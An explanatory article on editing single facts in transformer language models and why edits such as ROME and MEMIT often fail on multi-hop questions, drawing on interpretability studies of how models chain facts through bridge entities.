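# Whether transformers store facts as linked chains, and what this means for editing one fact at a time

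## Facts, chains of facts and single-fact edits

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. As a model learns to predict text, it also learns facts about people, places and things, which it can later reproduce without being given a document. These facts are stored somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some facts go out of date and others were wrong to begin with, but retraining a large model to correct a few of them is slow and expensive. Many editing methods instead compute a small change to the weights, meant to replace one fact and leave the rest unchanged.

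The methods mostly succeed at that narrow task. An edited model will usually give the new fact when asked for it, even if the question is worded differently from the edit, but it often fails when a question needs the new fact as a step towards a further one. One explanation is that facts a model uses together are linked inside it, so an edit to one has to fit in with the rest of the chain. Whether that is right depends on how transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, store and combine facts, and researchers disagree about both.

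### A chain of two facts

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the baseball player Eddie Mathews as an example: (Eddie Mathews, country of citizenship, United States). The object of this triple is the subject of a second one, (United States, capital, Washington D.C.). Together they answer a two-hop question, which the paper gives the model as a sentence to complete: "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". Questions with two or more such steps are called multi-hop.

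The country is the bridge entity, the term Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) use in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* for the item that joins the two triples. The question describes the country without naming it. A model could write the country down first and then give its capital. If it answers at once, any combining of the two triples has to happen inside the network, which is called latent reasoning.

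Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, define an edit as a pair of triples that share a subject and a relation but differ in the object. Changing the first fact gives the single-fact edit (Eddie Mathews, country of citizenship, United States → United Kingdom). The capital of the United Kingdom stays the same, and the model already had that fact before the edit. The correct answer to the two-hop question therefore becomes London, although "London" does not appear in the edit.

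### From prompt to answer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside such models. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines step by step. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smaller model on which Yao and colleagues ran most of their tests, has 32 layers.

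The vector that the network holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of layer l on token i as a sum:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The layer adds two outputs to the old state. The first, a, comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. The state at each position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones, so the state at "Mathews" cannot reflect the words "was a citizen of" that come after it. The second, m, comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately.

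After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Within a run, a layer can use what earlier layers produced but not what later layers produce. So if a model answers the Mathews question by first identifying the country, it must do so early enough for a later layer to retrieve the capital.

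Editors target MLP layers because of the view that these layers act as key-value memories. An MLP layer has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret each row of the first matrix as a key and each row of the second as a value. The layer compares the incoming state with every key and computes a number for each, which is large when the two match. It then adds each key's value, a vector, to its output in proportion to that number.

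To find out what activates the keys, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and showed annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, and in the upper layers it was more often a shared subject, such as television programmes. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the next token a value ranked highest matched the token that followed its key's best example in up to 3.5% of cases, which is a small share but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

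What a layer returns about Eddie Mathews is likely to be a blend of many memories rather than the content of a single memory devoted to him. In the same experiments, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its memories.

### Causal tracing

To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues damaged the input and tested what would restore the correct answer. Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

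In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the restored run, the subject stays noisy, but the experimenter puts back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer and lets the network continue from there. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that one state held enough information to restore the answer. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of which states can do this.

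The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt, just before the output, also mattered, as expected. Restoring only the MLP contribution at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contribution recovered just 1.6.

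From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and return properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could hold any fact.

The evidence has three weaknesses. No single site restores even half of the lost probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the method is very sensitive to the amount of noise, since a model can still reach the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. And the place where tracing finds a fact may not be the best place to edit it, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines.

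### Writing a new fact into the weights

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is the method that Meng and colleagues built on their hypothesis. It belongs to the locate-then-edit family, which changes the layers that the researchers judge to hold the fact. ROME takes the second weight matrix of one middle MLP layer, W, and treats it as a memory in which Wk ≈ v for every key k and value v that the layer has learned to pair. To insert a new pair, it looks for a matrix Ŵ that returns exactly v for the new k and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. The solution needs no further training:

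Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between what the layer should return for k and what it returns now. When Ŵ is multiplied by k, the denominator cancels and the result is v. C summarises the directions that keys usually take, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. For another key k′, the layer's output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, so the output stays nearly the same for keys that have little in common with k beyond what all keys share. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

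The key k represents the subject. For the Mathews edit, one would feed the model short texts that end in "Eddie Mathews", read the activations inside the chosen MLP layer at the last token of the name, and average them. Meng and colleagues used 50 random openings of two to ten tokens so the key would not depend on any one context.

The value v represents that subject's new property. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model complete a statement of Eddie Mathews's citizenship with "United Kingdom" when used as the layer's output at the end of "Eddie Mathews". A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model continues "Eddie Mathews is a", to preserve the model's description of what he is. ROME changes the weights only after it has computed both vectors. On a standard question-answering test, it raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited facts from 22.2% to 99.8%.

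*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads each change evenly over a range of MLP layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a null-space constraint, which restricts the change to directions that don't affect the layer's output for preserved keys.

The recipe omits two things that matter for chains. First, the key does not depend on the relation, so the altered value is retrieved whenever the subject's name appears, whatever the question is about. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured this effect in three models edited with MEMIT. The models favoured the newly written object in 70% to 75% of cases when asked about a different property of the same subject, compared with 18% to 21% when asked about the same relation for a different subject. Second, the search for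 v stops once the model outputs "United Kingdom", without checking whether the new vector leads later layers to what the model stores about the United Kingdom.

### Reading hidden states and swapping them

Researchers use three main methods to find out how a model handles the country in the Mathews question. Much of the disagreement about chains is over how far to trust each method.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix U directly to a hidden state h, skipping the remaining layers. The result, softmax(Uh), gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The method takes little compute and no training, but it works badly in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes its unfaithfulness there as well established.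 *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives a case in which the logit lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21, but a variant that learns to convert each layer's states produces interpretable results earlier.

It also reads one token at a time. Yang and colleagues, for example, score a model's recall of a bridge entity by the first token of its name. In the Mathews edit, that score would not distinguish the old country from the new one, because both names begin with "United".

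Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced Patchscopes, which uses a model's ability to describe things to interpret its hidden states. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a second prompt that encourages it to explain what it is given. During the second run, the experimenter replaces the hidden state at a placeholder token with the saved one and reads what the model writes next. Yao and colleagues use a second prompt that gives one-line descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with an "x", whose state they replace. If the saved state comes from the end of "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of" and the model then describes the United Kingdom, the bridge entity can be decoded from that state.

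This method works in early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers and got descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. They also point out that the layers above the insertion keep computing and can add information. If a state for the United Kingdom is inserted into "The capital of X is", the model may output "London" even though the state contained nothing about London, because the model looked up the capital during the second run. The inserted state is the only information from the original prompt that reaches the second run.

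Neither method shows whether the model uses the information found. A model might answer "Washington D.C." from a direct association with Mathews and still produce a readable "United States" as a by-product of reading the sentence, even though no later layer uses it. Lincroft and colleagues also note that information a model does rely on may never appear among the top tokens of a logit lens.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another and observes the effect on the output. In causal tracing, a version of this method, the second prompt is a noisy copy of the first. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using two real prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Mathews question and the same question about a British player. Copying a state from the British run into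 the Mathews run tests whether that state is enough to change the answer to London. To test whether the model needs a certain state to reach "Washington D.C.", the experimenter instead corrupts that state in a run that would otherwise succeed.

A component can be enough to produce a result without being needed for it. If two components can each do the job alone, disrupting either one changes nothing, so both appear unused. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed.

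A successful patch shows what a state can do, but not what it normally does. Suppose that patching a strong "United Kingdom" state into the last token of the Mathews question changes the answer to London. The later layers can then evidently turn a country into its capital, but the patch does not show whether the model normally puts a country at that position, or whether its usual answer depends on it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several results that agree: patching restores the behaviour, removing the component destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find it. It also calls for a control in which the experimenter patches in unrelated states.

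### The failure on chained questions

Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE to test whether editing a fact also changes a model's answers to questions that depend on it. They drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, using only 37 common relations and well-known entities. They discarded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall, so that a missing fact would not be mistaken for a failure to combine facts. ChatGPT wrote three phrasings of a question for each chain. Most of the edits are deliberately absurd. One item makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The creator's employer is then based in Beijing instead of Emeryville, California. The counterfactual part, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 items, of which Zhong and colleagues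 used 3,000 in their experiments. A smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 items based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023.

Multi-hop accuracy is the share of chained questions that the model answers correctly. Zhong and colleagues count an item as correct if the model gets any one of its three phrasings right, which is generous. Yao and colleagues use hop-wise accuracy to mean the share of single facts along the chains that the model gets right. *PokeMQA* (2023) had used the same name for a stricter measure, the share of questions for which every step of the model's written reasoning is correct, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

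Yao and colleagues obtained the following percentages on MQuAKE-CF with the instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

| | Llama-3-8B, hop-wise | Llama-3-8B, multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B, hop-wise | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 79.0 | 27.0 | 73.4 | 40.7 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 75.4 | 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 82.6 | 11.1 |
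| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 73.8 | 12.6 |

After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B answers more single-fact questions correctly than before, but fewer chained questions. If success on each hop were independent of the others, a model with 86.8% accuracy per hop would answer about 75% of two-hop questions and 57% of four-hop ones. The edited model answers 17.6% of chained questions overall. The unedited model also falls short of this kind of estimate. At 79.0% per hop, it should answer between 39% and 62%, but it answers 27.0%. Some of the gap therefore existed before editing, as these models are poor at combining even familiar facts without writing out the steps. Editing makes the problem worse, and much more so in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3-8B.

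The original tests in 2023 showed the same pattern. After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the edited facts, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 40.5% to 7.0%. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning raised that accuracy only to 11.8%.

After the Mathews edit, Yao and colleagues got "Moscow" from the model edited with MEMIT and "Birmingham" from the one edited with AlphaEdit. Neither is the old answer. Moscow is the capital of the wrong country, and Birmingham is a city in the right country, though it could also be the one in Alabama. By contrast, *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the old answer remains. The edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain, and the model names Hartford when asked for Spain's capital. But when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country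 of citizenship, it still answers "Madrid". This edit changes the second step of the chain, whereas the Mathews edit changes the first.

A single multi-hop score does not show such differences. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore separates 240 two-hop questions with the edit in the first hop from 359 with the edit in the second. For each group, it scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the full question. The multi-hop score would fall if the edit failed, if it damaged the unedited fact, or if the model could not combine two facts it had right, but only the last of these is a failure to chain facts.

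The failure is more limited in the latest models. Ye and colleagues applied several classic editing methods to these models and asked them complex questions as an ordinary chatbot user would, with no special prompting. A high proportion of the answers took the edit into account. So the failure mostly concerns direct answers, where the model has to produce "London" as its next words. Yao and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it breaks a complex question into simpler ones and keeps each intermediate answer in the text for later steps to use. Once a model has written that Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom, it only has to answer a single-fact question, which it could always do. Written reasoning helped GPT-J only a little in 2023, which fits with Ye and colleagues' finding that success depends strongly on the underlying model's abilities.

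They also give a general reason to expect trouble with direct answers. The text of an edit specifies only what the model should output after that text. Indefinitely many settings of the weights would make the model output "United Kingdom" for Mathews' citizenship, and these settings can produce completely different answers about the capital of his country. The setting an editor reaches depends on the model's existing structure and the details of the method. A model can therefore answer "United Kingdom" for Mathews' citizenship and "Moscow" for the capital of his country without any paradox.

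### Three claims about links

The statement that a model links its facts can mean three things. It may be a claim about storage, that the weights contain something connecting Mathews' citizenship to the capital of that country, beyond the two separate facts. It may be a claim about computation, that the model answers the question by finding the country and using it to find the capital. Or it may be a claim about editing, that a method which changes one triple and ignores the rest of the chain will fail. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the next.

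In a small hypothetical network, an early MLP layer pairs the name Mathews with the United Kingdom, and a late one pairs countries with their capitals. The network learned the two pairings from separate texts, and neither set of weights contains information about the other. When the network is asked the two-hop question of what the capital of Mathews's country is, the early layer adds the country to the hidden state at "Mathews". Attention carries it to the last token, where it matches a key in the late layer, which adds "London". The link between Mathews and London exists only in the hidden states during that run and is not stored in the weights. If an edit to the early layer then pairs a French cook's name with France, the network will give Paris as the capital of the cook's country without any further change.

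A single-fact edit would also carry through by itself in this network, so the claim about editing is false here. The claim becomes true with a small change to the example. Suppose the editor writes a value vector that is good enough to make the model output "United Kingdom" when asked about Mathews' citizenship, but is too far from the vector that the late layer maps to the United Kingdom. The model then answers the direct question correctly but fails the chained one, even though it stores no chain. A better vector would fix this without any edit to the stored capital.

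A model could just as well give the answer without ever computing the country. If "Mathews" and "Washington D.C." appeared together often enough in the training text, the weights may connect them directly. This is called direct recall, or a shortcut. Editing Mathews' citizenship would leave that connection unchanged. Yang and colleagues point out that if models generally answer this way, editing the base facts will never be enough, because the model doesn't use those facts to produce the answer.

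The two defects should produce different wrong answers. If a shortcut survives the edit, the model should give the old answer, Washington D.C., whereas a misplaced vector should lead to something odder, and "Moscow" could be an example. Average multi-hop accuracy doesn't distinguish the two defects because it counts both answers as wrong.

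## The view that models work through the chain link by link

The most intuitive account of how a model answers the Mathews question is that it first finds the country and then finds that country's capital, as a person would. On this view, early layers identify the bridge entity, middle layers carry it to the last token of the question, and later layers use it to look up the second fact. The components that carry out such an inference, and the connections between them, form a reasoning circuit. These components include MLP layers and attention heads, the parallel units that move information within each attention layer.

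Yao and colleagues write the idea as a composition of functions. For two hops, it is:

F₂(F₁(e₁, r₁), r₂) = e₃

F₁ takes the first subject and relation, here Eddie Mathews and "country of citizenship", and returns the bridge entity, the United States. F₂ takes that country and the relation "capital" and returns Washington D.C. If an edit makes F₁ return the United Kingdom, F₂ should return London without being edited itself.

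In the prompt "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is", the two most important tokens are the "of" after "citizen", where the description of the country ends, and the final "is". The hidden state at "of" can draw on both the name and the relation, so the early layers can identify the country as the United States. In the middle layers, attention copies the country to "is", along with the information that the answer should be a capital. The later layers then retrieve the capital at that token.

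The second lookup, F₂, cannot start until the first, F₁, has produced its output. Because each layer has its own weights, F₂ depends on what the later layers have stored, even if earlier layers hold the same fact. This view can therefore explain why a model may recall each fact separately but fail to combine them.

### Signs of two hops

Yang and colleagues looked for each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether Stevie Wonder became more likely at the end of the description. In the best layer, this happened 71% of the time in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 78% of the time in the largest (70 billion), compared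 with 50% expected by chance.

For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state at the same token in the direction that made "Stevie" more likely. They then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named". It did so 64% of the time in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the largest model was no better at using the bridge entity, even though it was better at identifying it.

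In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But 71% times 64% is 45%, so the two successes coincided about as often as they would if they were unrelated. The evidence was much clearer for some types of question, such as those asking for the national anthem of the country led by a named president. Depending on the model, between 3 and 12 of the 52 types passed a stricter threshold of 64% for both hops together. Yang and colleagues concluded that the pathway exists but that its use depends heavily on the type of question. They measured only the direction of small changes, not how much the pathway contributes to the answer.

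### Reading the chain layer by layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six models answer two-hop questions. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, they would drop the Mathews question if the model completed "The capital of Eddie Mathews is" with "Washington D.C." For each model, they sampled between 172 and 656 questions that it answered correctly and for which it also got the first fact right.

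They used Patchscopes to read the hidden states at every layer. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in the correctly answered questions, and the share of questions in which it became readable at all.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, end of its description | Bridge entity, last token | Answer, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
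| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In all six models, the bridge entity became readable at the end of its description before the answer became readable at the last token, as the view predicts. The middle column fits less well, because in three of the models the answer became readable at the last token earlier, on average, than the bridge entity did, and the view predicts the opposite order. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show the order within any one question. Still, the mismatch is a reason to take seriously the doubts *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) raises about whether models follow circuits aligned with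 the hops.

Patchscopes can also make an entity appear too early, because the layers above the insertion keep processing the inserted state. They may compute "United States" from a hidden state that contains only the name Mathews and the relation "citizenship". The same could happen with the answer at the last token.

Biran and colleagues tested whether information moves from the end of the description to the last token by blocking the last token from attending to the end of the description, seven layers at a time. If the answer changed, information the model needed had passed between the two tokens in those layers. They also counted cases in which they could read the bridge entity at the last token or in the updates to it. At least one of these signs appeared in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. The blocking test alone doesn't identify the information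 that passed, which could have been the name of the first subject instead of the bridge entity.

The paper's title refers to its explanation of failures, which is that if a model identifies the bridge entity too late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it knew both facts but failed to combine them. The delay was smaller in three other models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failures than in correct answers.

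Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer. For example, if information about a country reached the last token at layer 20, inserting that state at layer 10 would let the layers in between process it a second time. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching could produce the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions.

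These repairs suggest that the models often had the information they needed but had too few layers left to use it. The percentages are generous, however, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. Biran and colleagues present the result as a measure of potential, since nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. They also expect models to have other pathways.

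### A circuit that forms late in training

Because nobody knows exactly which combinations of facts a commercial model was trained on, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. In one experiment they created 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. An eight-layer model learned these facts and many two-hop combinations of them. They then tested it on combinations they had left out of training.

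After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the unseen combinations had not risen above 9.2%. Training continued for about 50 times as many steps, and that accuracy became nearly perfect. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to compare the model at different points in training. In the final model, the layers up to layer 5 retrieve the first fact and place the bridge entity at the token for the first relation. The layers above then use the bridge entity to retrieve the second fact. The layer-5 state had very little influence on the answer when the model had only just learned its training data. Its influence grew a great deal as the model learned to answer unseen combinations, so the two-hop circuit formed alongside the ability it explains.

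The experiment also shows that a readable bridge entity can be misleading. The bridge entity was already prominent at layer 5 before the long period of improvement began, when the model was probably answering the training questions from memory. A logit lens reading alone would have suggested two-hop reasoning long before the model relied on the bridge entity.

### Swapping the bridge entity

If later layers compute F₂, then changing one of its inputs should change the answer predictably. Yao and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". They replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China, which should change the answer to "Renminbi". In other trials, they kept France but replaced "official currency" with "capital", which should produce "Paris".

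Swapping the bridge entity produced the predicted answer in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen, which is strong evidence that later layers can retrieve a fact about whatever country is represented at the last token. Swapping the relation did so in only 56% and 55% of cases, which suggests that F₂ does not have two neatly separable inputs. One possible reason is that the word "currency" is still in the prompt, where later layers can attend to it even after the swap.

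Yao and colleagues made these swaps only at the last token, so they tested only the end of the route. A model could respond to an inserted China without having found France in its early layers and moved it to the last token. The case for the full route combines the swaps with the layer-by-layer readings and the tests that blocked attention, each of which covers a different part.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. The method identifies features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and links them into circuits. The resulting map, called an attribution graph, shows which features were active and how they influenced one another and the output.

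One prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, features for "Texas" and for "say a capital" combine in the graph to produce "Austin". VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same test as the swap of France for China, but the researchers found the bridge entity differently and used a different kind of model. The test covers a single, very familiar chain, so it is weak evidence of how often the model works this way. The swap tests in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* also suggest a division between early and late layers in the small open model Gemma-2-2B, but they cover only two circuits for capitals.

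### Two ways for a chain to break

A model may know that Fyodor Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that its capital is Moscow, yet fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country. Yao and colleagues divided such failures into two groups. In the "inconsistent" group, the model can reach the same answer through the same bridge entity (here, Russia) from another starting point, such as a different Russian. In the "incorrect" group, it never does. They then used Patchscopes to see which information was present. The percentages for Llama-3-8B are below.

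| Readable information | Correct | Inconsistent | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, end of its description | 63.1 | 75.2 | 48.7 |
| Bridge entity, last token | 67.8 | 59.8 | 17.7 |
| Second relation, last token | 66.9 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Answer, last token | 56.5 | 22.7 | 18.3 |

In the inconsistent group, the bridge entity reached the last token almost as often as in the correct group, but the answer appeared there far less often. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal, with Russia present at the last token but not strongly enough to trigger the lookup of its capital. In the incorrect group, the bridge entity was readable at the end of its description in about half the cases but seldom at the last token. When it did appear there, it first appeared around layer 21 on average, compared with layer 13 in the correct group. Yao and colleagues call this failed propagation,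 because the model finds the country but does not move it to where the second lookup happens.

They tested the diagnosis by trying to repair both kinds of failure. Back-patching, which they use to strengthen information already present at a token, worked better for the inconsistent group. Copying the state from the end of the description directly to the last token usually worked better for the incorrect group. This difference suggests that the two groups fail for different reasons.

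Failed propagation is better supported than "weak signal", because the readings show the bridge entity missing from the last token. "Weak signal" is more of an interpretation, because Patchscopes shows whether an entity is readable but not how strongly the state represents it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge entity was readable at the last token in 64% of the inconsistent cases and only 53% of the correct ones. The later layers may have received a strong signal in a form they could not use.

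### Heads that pass the bridge entity on

If the two hops happen at different depths, different attention heads should matter for each. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for such heads in GPT-2 Large, an older model with 36 layers and 720 heads. They paired each of 100 two-hop questions with a corrupted version that had a different subject. For example, one question asked for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship (Portugal), and the corrupted version asked the same about Lionel Messi.

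They ran the Messi version, restored the output of one head from the Santos run, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the Santos answer. If m is the model's preference for the Santos answer over the Messi answer, the effect of a head is:

(m restored − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

A head's effect measures how much of the preference it would restore by itself, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all. The researchers calculated this effect once for the question about the country alone and once for the full question.

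Only 54 heads recovered at least 1% of either preference. Of these, 14 had more than twice as much effect on the bridge entity as on the final answer, 9 showed the reverse, and 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for the heads that mainly restored the bridge entity and 31 for those that mainly restored the answer. A gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of head did not differ in depth (p = 0.016).

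This supports only a loose order between the two steps. Most of the heads were involved in both, and Zhao and colleagues take this overlap as an argument against a rigid division by layer. They also measured the effect on the bridge entity with a question that asked for the country directly, so a head that helps the model answer "Portugal" may not be one that finds Portugal on the way to a further fact.

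Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for heads that carry the bridge entity in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and kept only those for which the model could recall both facts and could not produce the answer from part of the question alone.

The researchers scored each head by adding its importance for the first-hop question to its importance for the two-hop question, then subtracting its importance when the question named the bridge entity. Heads that pass on a bridge entity should score highly, because they have nothing to pass on when the question already supplies it. The researchers then discarded any head they could disable without making the right answer less likely. This left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each model, that were important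 in all five languages. Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish also each had their own set of heads, and these sets overlapped very little.

Disabling all the shared heads together reduced the typical probability of the right answer by a factor of about 2 to 8, depending on the model and language. On the logarithmic scale that Kim and colleagues used, the drop was 39 to 89 times as large as the drop from disabling random heads in the same layers. They also doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of the failures in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen, compared with about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen when they doubled the output of random heads.

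The location of the heads fits the view fairly well. In Llama, most lie between layers 14 and 38 of 80. In the closely related Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues could first read the bridge entity around layer 27 at the end of its description, and around layer 35 at the last token. In Qwen, the heads are most common somewhat later, between layers 47 and 57 of 80.

It is less certain that the shared heads carry the bridge entity itself. The ranking that Kim and colleagues used has a rank correlation of 0.96 with one based only on importance for the two-hop question. They therefore selected mostly for heads that matter when a model answers two-hop questions, so it is unsurprising that disabling them damages the answers. They used Patchscopes to check for the bridge entity only for the language-specific heads, and even there they read the hidden state of the whole layer, not the output of the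 head.

One of their measurements also bears on the idea of a weak signal. The outputs of the shared heads differed in size by only about 1% between the model's correct answers and its failures. Kim and colleagues leave the cause of the failures open, but a vector can have the right size and point in the wrong direction, so the heads may have produced output that later layers could not use. That would resemble the misplaced vector that might explain why the edited model placed Mathews's capital in Moscow.

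### What this would mean for an edit

Yao and colleagues conclude that an edit at a single depth can work for only part of the circuit. ROME writes a fact into an early layer, and the edit takes effect when a representation of the subject passes through that layer. In the question about the capital of Picasso's country, the model needs the edited fact, that Hartford is the capital of Spain, for the second hop. It does not work out that the country is Spain until after the edited layer, so the later layers still return "Madrid".

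An edit in a late layer should have the opposite problem. WISE, another editing method, adds new weights to a late layer and uses them only when the input resembles the edited fact. If the edited fact is the first hop, the model has already looked up the old version by the time it reaches the new weights.

Yao and colleagues compared the two methods on chained questions, varying the position of the edited fact. In Llama-3-8B, ROME reached 16.7% accuracy when the edited fact came first and 7.8% when it came second, while WISE reached 49.9% and 67.4%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 10.6% and 8.3% for ROME, and 8.3% and 33.6% for WISE. As predicted, ROME did better in both models when the edited fact came first, and WISE did better when it came second, although the difference for ROME in Qwen was small.

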